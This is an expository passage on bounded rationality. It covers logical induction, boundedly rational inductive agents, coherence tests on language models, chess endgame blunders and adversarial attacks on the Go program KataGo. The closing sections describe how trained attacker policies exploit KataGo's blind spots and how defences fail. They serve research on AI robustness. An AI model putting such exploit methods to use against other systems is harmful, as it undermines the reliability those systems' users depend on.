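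AI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also vary how long they think. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen et al., 2024) found that these models used a lot of computation on very easy problems for little benefit, often solving a problem again after reaching the right answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested models on puzzles of increasing size. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then wrote less even though they were still under their token limit.

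Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies. The repeated solutions to easy problems look like a clear waste, because more thinking was unlikely to change a correct answer. The shorter reasoning on the hardest puzzles is more difficult to judge. If a model had almost no chance of solving a puzzle, stopping early may have been the best use of its computation, just as a person without a computer might sensibly refuse to test a 40-digit number for primality. Even so, a low chance of success wouldn't justify presenting a wrong solution as correct.

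## Judging an agent by whether efficient strategies can beat it

If an agent has credence 0.7 in an unproved theorem, an opponent needs a proof to be certain of winning money from it, but the classical argument from sure loss doesn't depend on how hard that proof is to find. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, so an agent can avoid sure loss only by being logically omniscient.

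*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the argument by limiting the opponent to efficient strategies. Incoherence is then a defect only if such a strategy could profit from it without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues later applied a similar idea to choices, such as whether to take a payoff that depends on a remote digit of pi or a guaranteed payoff of 0.6.

### A market in sentences

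Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's credences as prices. A share in a sentence φ of arithmetic is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. On day *n* the agent will buy or sell shares in φ at the price Pₙ(φ), its credence in φ that day. The agent must write down its credences every day, which separates what it already believes from what it could work out with more time.

A slow process proves theorems. Dₙ is the finite set of sentences it has proved by day *n*, and each set includes the one before. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

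A trader is a strategy for profiting from the agent's mistakes. For each day, it has a rule that determines how many shares to buy and sell, given all the prices so far, including that day's. A trader is efficient if a program can write out the rule for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. The program can therefore run for longer each day, but its running time can't grow exponentially.

Some sentences may never have a proof or a refutation, so there has to be a way to value shares that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds, which here are assignments of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world may still be impossible, as long as nothing proved so far rules it out. If Tᵢ is the trade on day *i* and W(…) is the value of a collection of trades in world W, a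 trader exploits the agent when the set of values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for all days *n* and all worlds W plausible on day *n*,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain an unlimited amount.

Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 10. On day 9 the sentence is still false in some plausible world, where the trader is down 4.5. On day 10 the trader's ten shares, which cost 5, are worth 10 in every plausible world. It gains another 0.5 every day after that.

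A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ has a proof, and the agent prices them at 0.2 and 0.3. A trader who buys one share of each pays 0.5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the pair is worth at least 1 in every plausible world.

An agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such an agent a logical inductor. The person with credence 0.7 in a theorem T can meet this criterion if she stays at 0.7 for a year or a century, but not if she stays there forever. A trader can efficiently follow the rule "buy a share of T every day", even if nobody yet has a reason to do so. If her credence never changed, this trader would gain 0.3 a day once T was proved.

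### Finding prices that no trader can beat

It isn't obvious that any agent could meet this criterion, because the agent has to set each day's prices to account for trades that depend on those prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A share in that sentence is worth 1 if the price is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so a trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would profit at any price.

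Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that trades change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must pass through a price at which it does neither. A logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such self-referring sentences, one for each day, approach 0.5. They get so close that no efficient trader can tell whether the next price will be above or below 0.5.

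The algorithm that sets the prices has four steps each day:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list of all the efficient ones.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could cost a copy more than its budget in a plausible world.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving weight 2^(−*k*−*b*) to the copy of trader *k* with budget *b*.
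4. It searches for prices at which the large trader gains at most 2^(−*n*) in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that such prices exist.

By day *n* the large trader has gained at most 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−*n*), which is always less than 1, so it doesn't exploit the agent. If any efficient trader did, one of its budgeted copies would too, and the large trader would receive a fixed fraction of that unlimited profit. The other copies' losses could reduce this by at most 2, because their weighted budgets total at most 2. The large trader would then exploit the agent, which contradicts the bound on its gains, so no efficient trader exploits the agent.

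### What the prices learn about pi

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties of logical inductors from this single criterion, usually by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could profit forever by buying at the low price and selling at the high one. The limiting prices are also coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute.

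Giving every theorem a price of 1 in the limit would be easy on its own, because a program could price everything at 0 and raise each theorem to 1 when its proof arrived. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … efficiently, even if their proofs are enormously long. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as *n* grows.

So for large enough *n*, the agent is nearly certain of the *n*-th theorem by day *n*, no matter how much later it is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

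For the digits of pi, let φₙ be the claim that the 2ⁿ-th binary digit is 1. The known methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps to find this digit, which is more time than an efficient trader has on day *n*. Suppose also that no efficient rule, even one that uses the agent's prices, can pick out an endless series of these digits in which 1 turns up more or less than half the time. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1/2 as *n* grows.

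If the price kept dropping below 0.45, a trader could buy a share each time. About half of the shares would pay 1, so the trader would gain at least 0.05 per share on average. It could limit its risk by waiting for proofs about earlier digits before buying more.

A similar argument shows that Pₙ("the digit is 1") + Pₙ("the digit is 0") → 1. If the sum stayed at 0.9, a trader could buy both shares and make 0.1 for certain without knowing the digit.

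Coherence rules out a credence of 1/2 in any claim about a digit of pi, but a logical inductor must have credences close to 1/2 in such claims on day *n*, for all large enough *n*. When a proof settles one of these claims, the inductor's credence in it moves to 0 or 1.

### From credences to choices

Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard for an agent's choices directly. They report that a natural alternative, maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's prices as the probabilities, fails because it requires claims about what would happen if the agent chose differently, and those are hard to evaluate.

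The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round *t* it picks one of the available options, receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1, and doesn't learn what rewards the other options would have given. It also states an estimate *e*ₜ of the reward it will get. The agent aims only for the current round's reward and ignores any effect on later rounds.

Hypotheses play the part of the traders. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent, as Oesterheld and colleagues call it, must meet two conditions:

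- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates don't exceed its rewards on average. As *T* grows, the limit of (1/*T*) Σ(*e*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over rounds 1 to *T*, is at most 0.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. The record of those tests, Σ(*r*ₜ − promise), must fall without limit as those rounds go by.

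An agent may ignore a hypothesis that predicts a high reward only if it has repeatedly tested the hypothesis and received less than predicted. If the predictions are reliable, the agent must raise its own estimates to match them, and the rule against overestimation then requires it to earn that much.

### The remote digit and the sure 0.6

Suppose that in round *t* the agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. From round 333 onwards, these digits come after the 10^100-th. Suppose also that nothing with the agent's resources can predict them better than chance.

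One hypothesis recommends the sure 0.6 and promises 0.6. It always keeps its promise, so its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and from some round on its estimate is at least 0.6. By the rule against overestimation, its average reward must be at least 0.6 in the limit. If it bets on the digit in a fraction *f* of rounds, its average reward is about

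0.5*f* + 0.6(1 − *f*) = 0.6 − 0.1*f*,

so *f* must approach 0. In the long run, the agent takes the 0.6 almost every time.

If the sure payment were 0.4, that argument would show only that the agent earns at least 0.4, which it could do by always taking the sure payment. But another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Testing it earns 0.5 on average, so its record improves by about 0.01 per test and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent therefore has to earn at least 0.5 on average, which requires betting on the digit almost every time.

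The agent must occasionally bet on the digit even when the sure 0.6 is available, because a third hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 1. That promise exceeds the agent's estimate infinitely often, so the agent has to keep testing it. With each test, the agent loses 0.1 on average and the record falls by 0.5. If the agent ran these tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would run 20 of them in the first million rounds, losing about 2 points out of 600,000. A single bet on the digit therefore doesn't show a defect under this standard.

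The example assumes that somebody pays out after every round, even though nobody could calculate digits this far out. A logical inductor doesn't need feedback that quickly, because the proof of each digit can arrive at any later time.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Even an agent with unlimited computing power would fail on some problems. One example is the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and colleagues adapt from earlier work by two of them. An agent can take a sure 0.5 or open a box, which contains 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the sure 0.5, and is empty otherwise.

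Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, and always takes the better option. It knows what its own program will do, so it knows what is in the box.

| What the agent knows it will do | What is in the box | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0.5 | 1 | Open the box |
| Open the box | Nothing | Take the sure 0.5 |

In both cases the better option is the one the agent knows it won't take, so no deterministic agent can meet this ideal without contradicting itself. Falling short of it can therefore hardly be a defect in such an agent.

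A boundedly rational inductive agent that faces this offer repeatedly avoids that difficulty by taking the sure 0.5 in nearly every round. The hypothesis "take the sure 0.5 and expect 0.5" is always accurate, so the agent has to earn at least 0.5 on average, and it earns nothing when it opens the box. The hypothesis "open the box and expect 1" loses a full point from its record each time the agent tests it.

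A critic might object that the agent keeps walking away from a box with 1 in it. Many theories of learning judge an agent by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best fixed option would have earned over the same rounds. On that measure, the agent does badly:

| Share of rounds in which the agent takes the sure 0.5 | Agent's average reward | "Always sure 0.5" would have paid | "Always the box" would have paid | Average regret |
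|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent with the least regret earns only half as much as the one that always takes the sure 0.5. The figures for "always the box" are also misleading, because an agent that always opened the box would always have found it empty. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an agent with its own source of randomness could make its average regret vanish, but they find it implausible that rationality should require an agent to randomise.

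*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes another approach to agents that are part of the world they predict. It gives them an oracle, a device that answers questions about the agents' own predictions, and proves that a consistent oracle can exist. This deals with self-reference but doesn't show what to expect of an agent that has to compute its own answers.

### An auction among hypotheses

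Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build an agent that meets their standard. Each round, the agent holds an auction in which every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the agent gets.

Every hypothesis also receives an allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid out to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero. The hypothesis that promises 0.6 for the sure payment gets back exactly what it pays, so it never runs out of money. The one that promises 1 for the digit loses 0.5 on average each time it wins, and must then accumulate more allowance before it can bid as much again. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate without winning,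 it must have spent its unlimited allowance on promises that failed, so its record has fallen without limit. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the allowances handed out, so its average overestimation goes to zero.

The agent has to compute slightly more than the hypotheses do. If each hypothesis takes at most order *g*(*t*) steps in round *t*, the agent can meet the standard in order *g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) steps, where *q* grows without limit but as slowly as we like. Order *g*(*t*) steps are not enough if, in infinitely many rounds, the agent has more than one option and its estimate is below 1. If they were, one of the hypotheses could simulate the agent, always recommend an option that the agent will reject, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, because it would never follow the recommendation.

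This makes the standard weaker than bounded optimality, which compares a program with every other program that the same machine can run. The agent only has to avoid being beaten by strategies with slightly fewer resources than it has. It might lose forever to a rival with equal computing power, and that wouldn't count as a defect.

### Two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 0.7 each if both cooperate and 0.3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

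When two copies of the same deterministic, boundedly rational inductive agent play each other repeatedly, they always make the same move, because they start out the same and receive the same rewards. Each gets 0.7 whenever it cooperates and 0.3 whenever it defects. The hypothesis "cooperate and expect 0.7" is accurate whenever they follow it, so both agents must average 0.7, which requires them to cooperate almost every time. Neither learns what it would get by defecting alone, because that never happens.

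Agents that aren't copies can also learn to cooperate, but they don't have to. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, meaning a result that allows a wide range of outcomes. It implies that for any pattern of play that gives each player more on average than she could guarantee herself by always making the same move, there are boundedly rational inductive agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. In this game, a player can guarantee herself 0.3 by always defecting. Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so does a pattern of 99 per cent mutual defection and 1 per cent mutual cooperation, which gives each player 0.304. Any boundedly rational inductive agent that covers the simplest hypotheses earns at least 0.3 in the long run.

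These agents care only about the present round, so they don't cooperate out of fear of retaliation, as agents do in the usual folk theorems for repeated games. By contrast, agents that learn by minimising regret always end up defecting. The standard allows both results, so it doesn't determine whether defecting is a mistake.

Logical induction can also help a player predict its opponent, since, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, φ can be the sentence "my opponent will cooperate". A program such as FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor can adjust its confidence in φ before the search for a proof ends.

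### Any finite run of mistakes

A logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes. If someone sets all of its prices to zero on each of the first billion days and leaves the rest unchanged, the new sequence still meets the criterion. The two conditions on boundedly rational inductive agents also concern only the long run. So nobody could show that an agent violates either standard just by watching it, for however long. They would have to examine its program and prove that the mistakes will continue.

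A long run of errors may not show that an agent's credences were poor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a particular, very remote digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict those digits should have credence 1/2 in each sentence. If the digit for a block of a billion is even, the agent will have given 1/2 to a billion truths in a row, and its credences will look terrible although it had no better option.

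These standards also don't determine how an agent should answer a single question. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine what odds we should accept on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent must learn to treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets, but it needn't do so from the start. So if an agent faces Savage's bet only once, the theory allows either choice.

This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to evaluate an actual decision. For logical inductors, we can't repair it in general by setting deadlines for getting things right, because no program can calculate the deadlines for every theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every level below 1, such as 0.99, a deadline after which the theorem's price would always be above that level. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the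 same time, for a day after one of its deadlines on which its price was still too low. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem never converges to 1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

The algorithm for logical induction also uses its resources badly. Its inventors describe its running time as "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. It has no way of choosing which questions to prioritize. Watson, with seconds to solve Moriarty's logic problem, needs to think only about that problem, but a logical inductor spreads its work over all the traders on its list. Theories that account for the time and computation that thinking takes address this problem directly. Oesterheld and colleagues accept a similar trade-off when they compare their work with bounded optimality. They can build agents that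 meet their standard, whereas bounded-optimal programs are generally hard to design, but their agents behave sensibly only in the limit.

The standards are more useful for judging methods of learning. Suppose a program's design implies that its credence in "this digit is 1" will stay at 0.9 for every remote digit of pi. If about half of those digits are 1, a trader who sells a share each time will make about 0.4 per share indefinitely, as long as it waits for old bets to settle. We can identify this defect in the method without knowing any of the digits.

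### Which strategies should count?

Whether a mistake is a defect depends on which strategies we allow to exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it is mathematically convenient. They say that a narrower class, such as strategies that take about *n*² steps, would give less capable logical inductors that run faster. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise allow any class of hypotheses, including all computer programs of up to 8 megabytes. An agent may therefore meet the standard for one class and fail it for a larger one, and neither theory tells us which class to use. The choice is easier when we know what opponents an agent is likely to meet. (People have found strategies that reliably beat very strong Go programs, for example.)

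*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes classes of traders small enough to check on real systems, in which each trader can bet on at most *k* logically related claims at once. With *k* = 2, a trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two different wordings. With *k* = 3, it can also bet on the premises and conclusion of a single *modus ponens*. An agent passes at level (*k*, ε) if no such trader can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. Checking this takes polynomial time for any fixed *k*, but checking for full coherence is NP-complete, so it has no efficient method unless P equals NP.

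The test can distinguish easy consequences from remote ones. Suppose that Ines, in the example with the counters, has credence 1 in L3 and in each of her three conditionals, but 0.95 in L6, 0.90 in L9 and 0.85 in L12.

| What the trader does | Shares traded | Guaranteed profit | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells L3 and "if L3, then L6", buys L6 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Sells L3 and all three conditionals, buys L12 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

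With ε set at 0.02, Ines passes at *k* = 3 but fails at *k* = 5, because lapses that are tolerable at each step add up to one that is too large. Unlike the two theories that concern only the long run, this test evaluates her current credences. But the result depends on the values of *k* and ε, just as the verdict on a missed consequence depended on how many steps of inference we expected of her.

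Dragonevskiy also tried the idea on small language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Traders could guarantee profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting on the same claim in different formats or on a claim and its negation. He argues that the problem comes partly from how such models learn. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts φ and half from one who denies it, and each has a recognisable style. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give φ a probability of 0.6 when asked in one style and 0.4 in the other. A trader can buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, for a profit of 0.2 whether or not φ is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already does what its training rewards.

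Training a model against such traders reduced their profits from negated claims about a hundredfold, but in half of the runs the model's credences became uninformative. Adding a term that rewarded accurate confidence solved that problem. In the largest model, incoherence nearly vanished, but the model was almost certain about most claims. An agent with credence 1 in a falsehood and 0 in its negation is safe from any trader who only compares its credences with each other. To profit from that mistake, a trader needs bets that pay according to the truth. This is why logical induction relies on a steady supply of proofs, and boundedly rational inductive agents rely on a reward in every round.

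## Perfect play as a yardstick in chess and Go

Computers have worked out perfect play for some board games and for chess positions with only a few pieces left, so anyone can look up whether a move was a mistake. In the rest of chess and in Go, people rely on strong programs, which also make mistakes.

### Where perfect play is known

By Zermelo's theorem, every position in a game like chess has a value, the result under optimal play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) lists several grades of solution, which differ in how much of a game they cover. A game is weakly solved if we know the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures it. It is strongly solved if we have such a strategy for every position that can arise. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues found a perfect strategy for English draughts in 2007, as *Artificial Scientific Discovery*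 (2024) notes. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a computer proof that perfect play in Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, leads to a draw.

A weak solution is enough to play perfectly but not to mark someone else's game, because if both players have made mistakes, they may reach a position that the solution doesn't cover. Marking every move requires a strong solution, and chess has one only for endgames. An endgame tablebase lists the value of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. Lichess, a free chess site, explains that programs build tablebases by working backwards from checkmate or from known wins, much as the table for the game with five counters started from zero.

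The tables grow very quickly with each added piece, and a game of chess starts with 32. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the 6-piece set took up over a terabyte in an older format, and the first public 7-piece set, in 2012, took up about 140 terabytes. A newer format cut that to about 18 terabytes. A complete 7-piece set is now free to use, and part of the 8-piece set is also available. In May 2026, a forum user suggested that computing White's wins for all 8-piece endings would take about three years. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, the programmer who posts as syzygy called the underlying estimate far too optimistic and doesn't expect the full set before the end of 2030.

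### Twenty-five million endgame decisions

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a 6-piece tablebase to study human mistakes. The tablebase let them define a blunder simply as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They also considered using a chess engine, which would have let them study whole games. But an engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result, and there is no clear rule for when a lower score makes a move an error.

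Their data came from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They kept every decision with six or fewer pieces on the board, except in lost positions, where no move can make the result worse. That left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. To analyze time, they used games in which each player had three minutes in total.

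Researchers have measured the difficulty of a position by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If nine out of ten legal moves throw away the win, the blunder potential is 0.9, and a player moving at random would blunder 90 per cent of the time.

Real players do much better than that. A simple model roughly fits the results, in which a player is *c* times as likely to pick any given safe move as any given blunder. With a blunder potential of β, the chance of a blunder is then

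β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β).

The best fit was *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the top players, which gives these error rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8.3% |

The position affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points. That is a large gap in skill, since a player rated 600 points above an opponent can expect to score about 97 per cent. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than weak amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

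Anderson and colleagues then took a sample of 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a program to tell which were which.

| What the program knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| The blunder potential | 73% |
| Several measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Those measures, the ratings and the time | 75% |

Once the program had the measures of difficulty, the ratings and the time did not improve its predictions. In a related test, 720 visitors to chess forums looked at pairs of positions and guessed in which one White had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the program.

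Having more time left reduced errors mainly when players had less than about ten seconds, and above that the error rate changed little. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position. This doesn't show that thinking longer causes blunders, because people tend to think longer when they don't know what to do.

### The player or the position

Anderson and colleagues compare their result to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character when their situation explains it better. Someone who sees a player throw away a won endgame may conclude that the player is weak, when most of the legal moves would have thrown away the win.

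The position is a better guide than the player's skill to whether one move will be a mistake, but small differences in skill add up over a game. Suppose a player has to make 20 decisions, each with a blunder potential of 0.5. If the simple model is right and errors are independent, an amateur has about a 28 per cent chance of avoiding a blunder, and a top player about 82 per cent. The position's advantage as a predictor also depends on how much the positions in the sample varied. When Anderson and colleagues looked at 25 common positions one at a time, so that difficulty was constant, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy.

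The same figures suggest that a good move in a dangerous position reveals more about a player's skill than a good move in a safe one. At a blunder potential of 0.9, a top player is about one and a half times as likely as an amateur to avoid a blunder, while at 0.3 the two are almost equally likely.

The error rate is useful for assigning blame because it gives some idea of what to expect from a player. If 38 per cent of amateurs go wrong in a position, it seems harsh to single out one of them for doing so in a three-minute game. Still, a mistake can be both common and inexcusable, as Carr's examples of widespread biases show. The player may also have chosen to enter the dangerous position a few moves earlier, when a safer one was available. A tablebase evaluates each move separately, so that choice would not count as an error if it left the result under perfect play unchanged.

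In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues give, the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up, so the blunders weren't calculated risks. Even a highly rated player therefore can't be expected to do better than a beginner in every position.

### When every drawing move is optimal

Suppose White is in a drawn endgame and has two moves that keep the draw, which the tablebase marks as equally good. Each leaves Black with ten legal replies, of which nine lose after the first move and only one loses after the second. If Black is a typical amateur, the simple model gives a 38 per cent chance that he loses the draw after the first move and less than 1 per cent after the second.

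The first move is clearly better against a human being, and White's result is no worse even if Black replies perfectly. Anderson and colleagues mention this possibility, which chess programmers call speculative play, and suggest that choosing the less challenging move could count as a softer kind of blunder. They kept the simpler definition for their study. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* gives its highest grade, "ultra-strongly solved", only to games in which we also know a strategy that improves the chances of doing better than the game's value against a fallible opponent.

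Winning moves can differ too, and a program that always picks one may still go round in circles and never win, because each position along the way is still a win. The usual remedy is to record how many moves each win will take and choose the shortest. Even then, "optimal" depends on what counts as a result. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) points out that Othello players who care about the margin as well as who wins are playing a different game. Its best moves may be different.

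The yardstick is least helpful in lost positions, where every legal move is optimal. A handicap game of Go puts the stronger player in roughly this situation. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, with a handicap of two extra stones. Son puts Shin's starting advantage at about 18 points in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, so KataGo would presumably have lost every game against perfect replies. KataGo won the first game. Shin said that its second move may have been a mistake of about one point but had made a month of his preparation useless.

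Shin won the other two games. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said afterwards that the program's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. Such risks can make sense for a player trying to beat humans, but an ideal player that expects perfect replies has no reason to take them.

We could fix the yardstick by grading a move by how well it does against the actual opponent. But that would require a model of the opponent, and the best move would vary between opponents. A player can avoid part of this problem by considering only the moves that keep the best guaranteed result, then picking the one that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong. She uses the model only to break ties, so a bad model can't lead her to choose a losing move in a drawn position.

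### A weak player that beats KataGo

A perfect player secures the value of the game against any opponent, but a strong program has no such guarantee. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead. It learned mainly by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and they played by the ordinary rules.

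The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, this attacker lost the next thousand games.

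So they trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

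The amount of search KataGo does for a move is the number of visits it makes to positions. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human, but the attacker beat it at that setting in 97.3 per cent of a thousand games. More search helped only a little, as the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

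The same attacker loses to human amateurs and has learned very little about good Go, but people can learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help. He won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones, which would normally make the game hopeless for him. Others have since used the method against several more Go programs.

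### Patches and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. Soon the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own programme of extra practice, which had by then run for much longer. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the usual kind caused the blind spot. They trained new attackers against each defence.

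| Defence | KataGo-style victim's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every row except the top one describes a ring attack. In the top row, the attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then can't recapture where it needs to, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and a group it had evaluated as captured comes back to life.

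The defences did help somewhat. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, for example, won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computation. But attackers could find another variation, often with a small fraction of the victim's training computation. The variations look much alike to human players, who can handle all of them easily.

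Those measurements stop at a network from May 2024, and the news from 2026 is less systematic. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reported in August that Ke Jie, a former world champion who once lost to AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". He said a player can make chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses, even after giving it nine stones. His account is anecdotal, but it matches what Pelrine did. A month earlier, Shin had needed two extra stones to win his match by playing well, and he had said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

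### Losing to a weaker opponent

If KataGo lost to a stronger program, few people would call the loss a defect. It would show that better moves existed, but that was already known, and finding them might take more computation than KataGo has. Christensen makes the same allowance for Kasparov, who was a great player without being an ideal one.

The ring attacker can't have won by looking further ahead, because it plays badly against everyone else. Wang and colleagues looked for a circle of results in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Such a circle couldn't happen consistently if strength were a single quantity, so it points to a particular weakness in KataGo. The right reply to the attack is also simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a losing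 blunder that a human would not commit, and KataGo fails this test.

One could object that the contest was unfair because the attacker trained for a long time against a fixed copy of its victim. A grandmaster might also turn out to have a habit that loses games if her opponent had played millions of secret practice games against an exact copy of her. On this view, the attacker's weakness against other players shows only that it had specialised.

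This is a good reply to the claim that KataGo should have avoided its first loss, but it is less convincing for the hundredth. A grandmaster who had lost three large groups in the same way would start watching for rings, but a network with fixed weights will keep losing to the trick however often opponents use it. Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion rules out this kind of failure, in which a strategy that takes little compute keeps profiting without limit.

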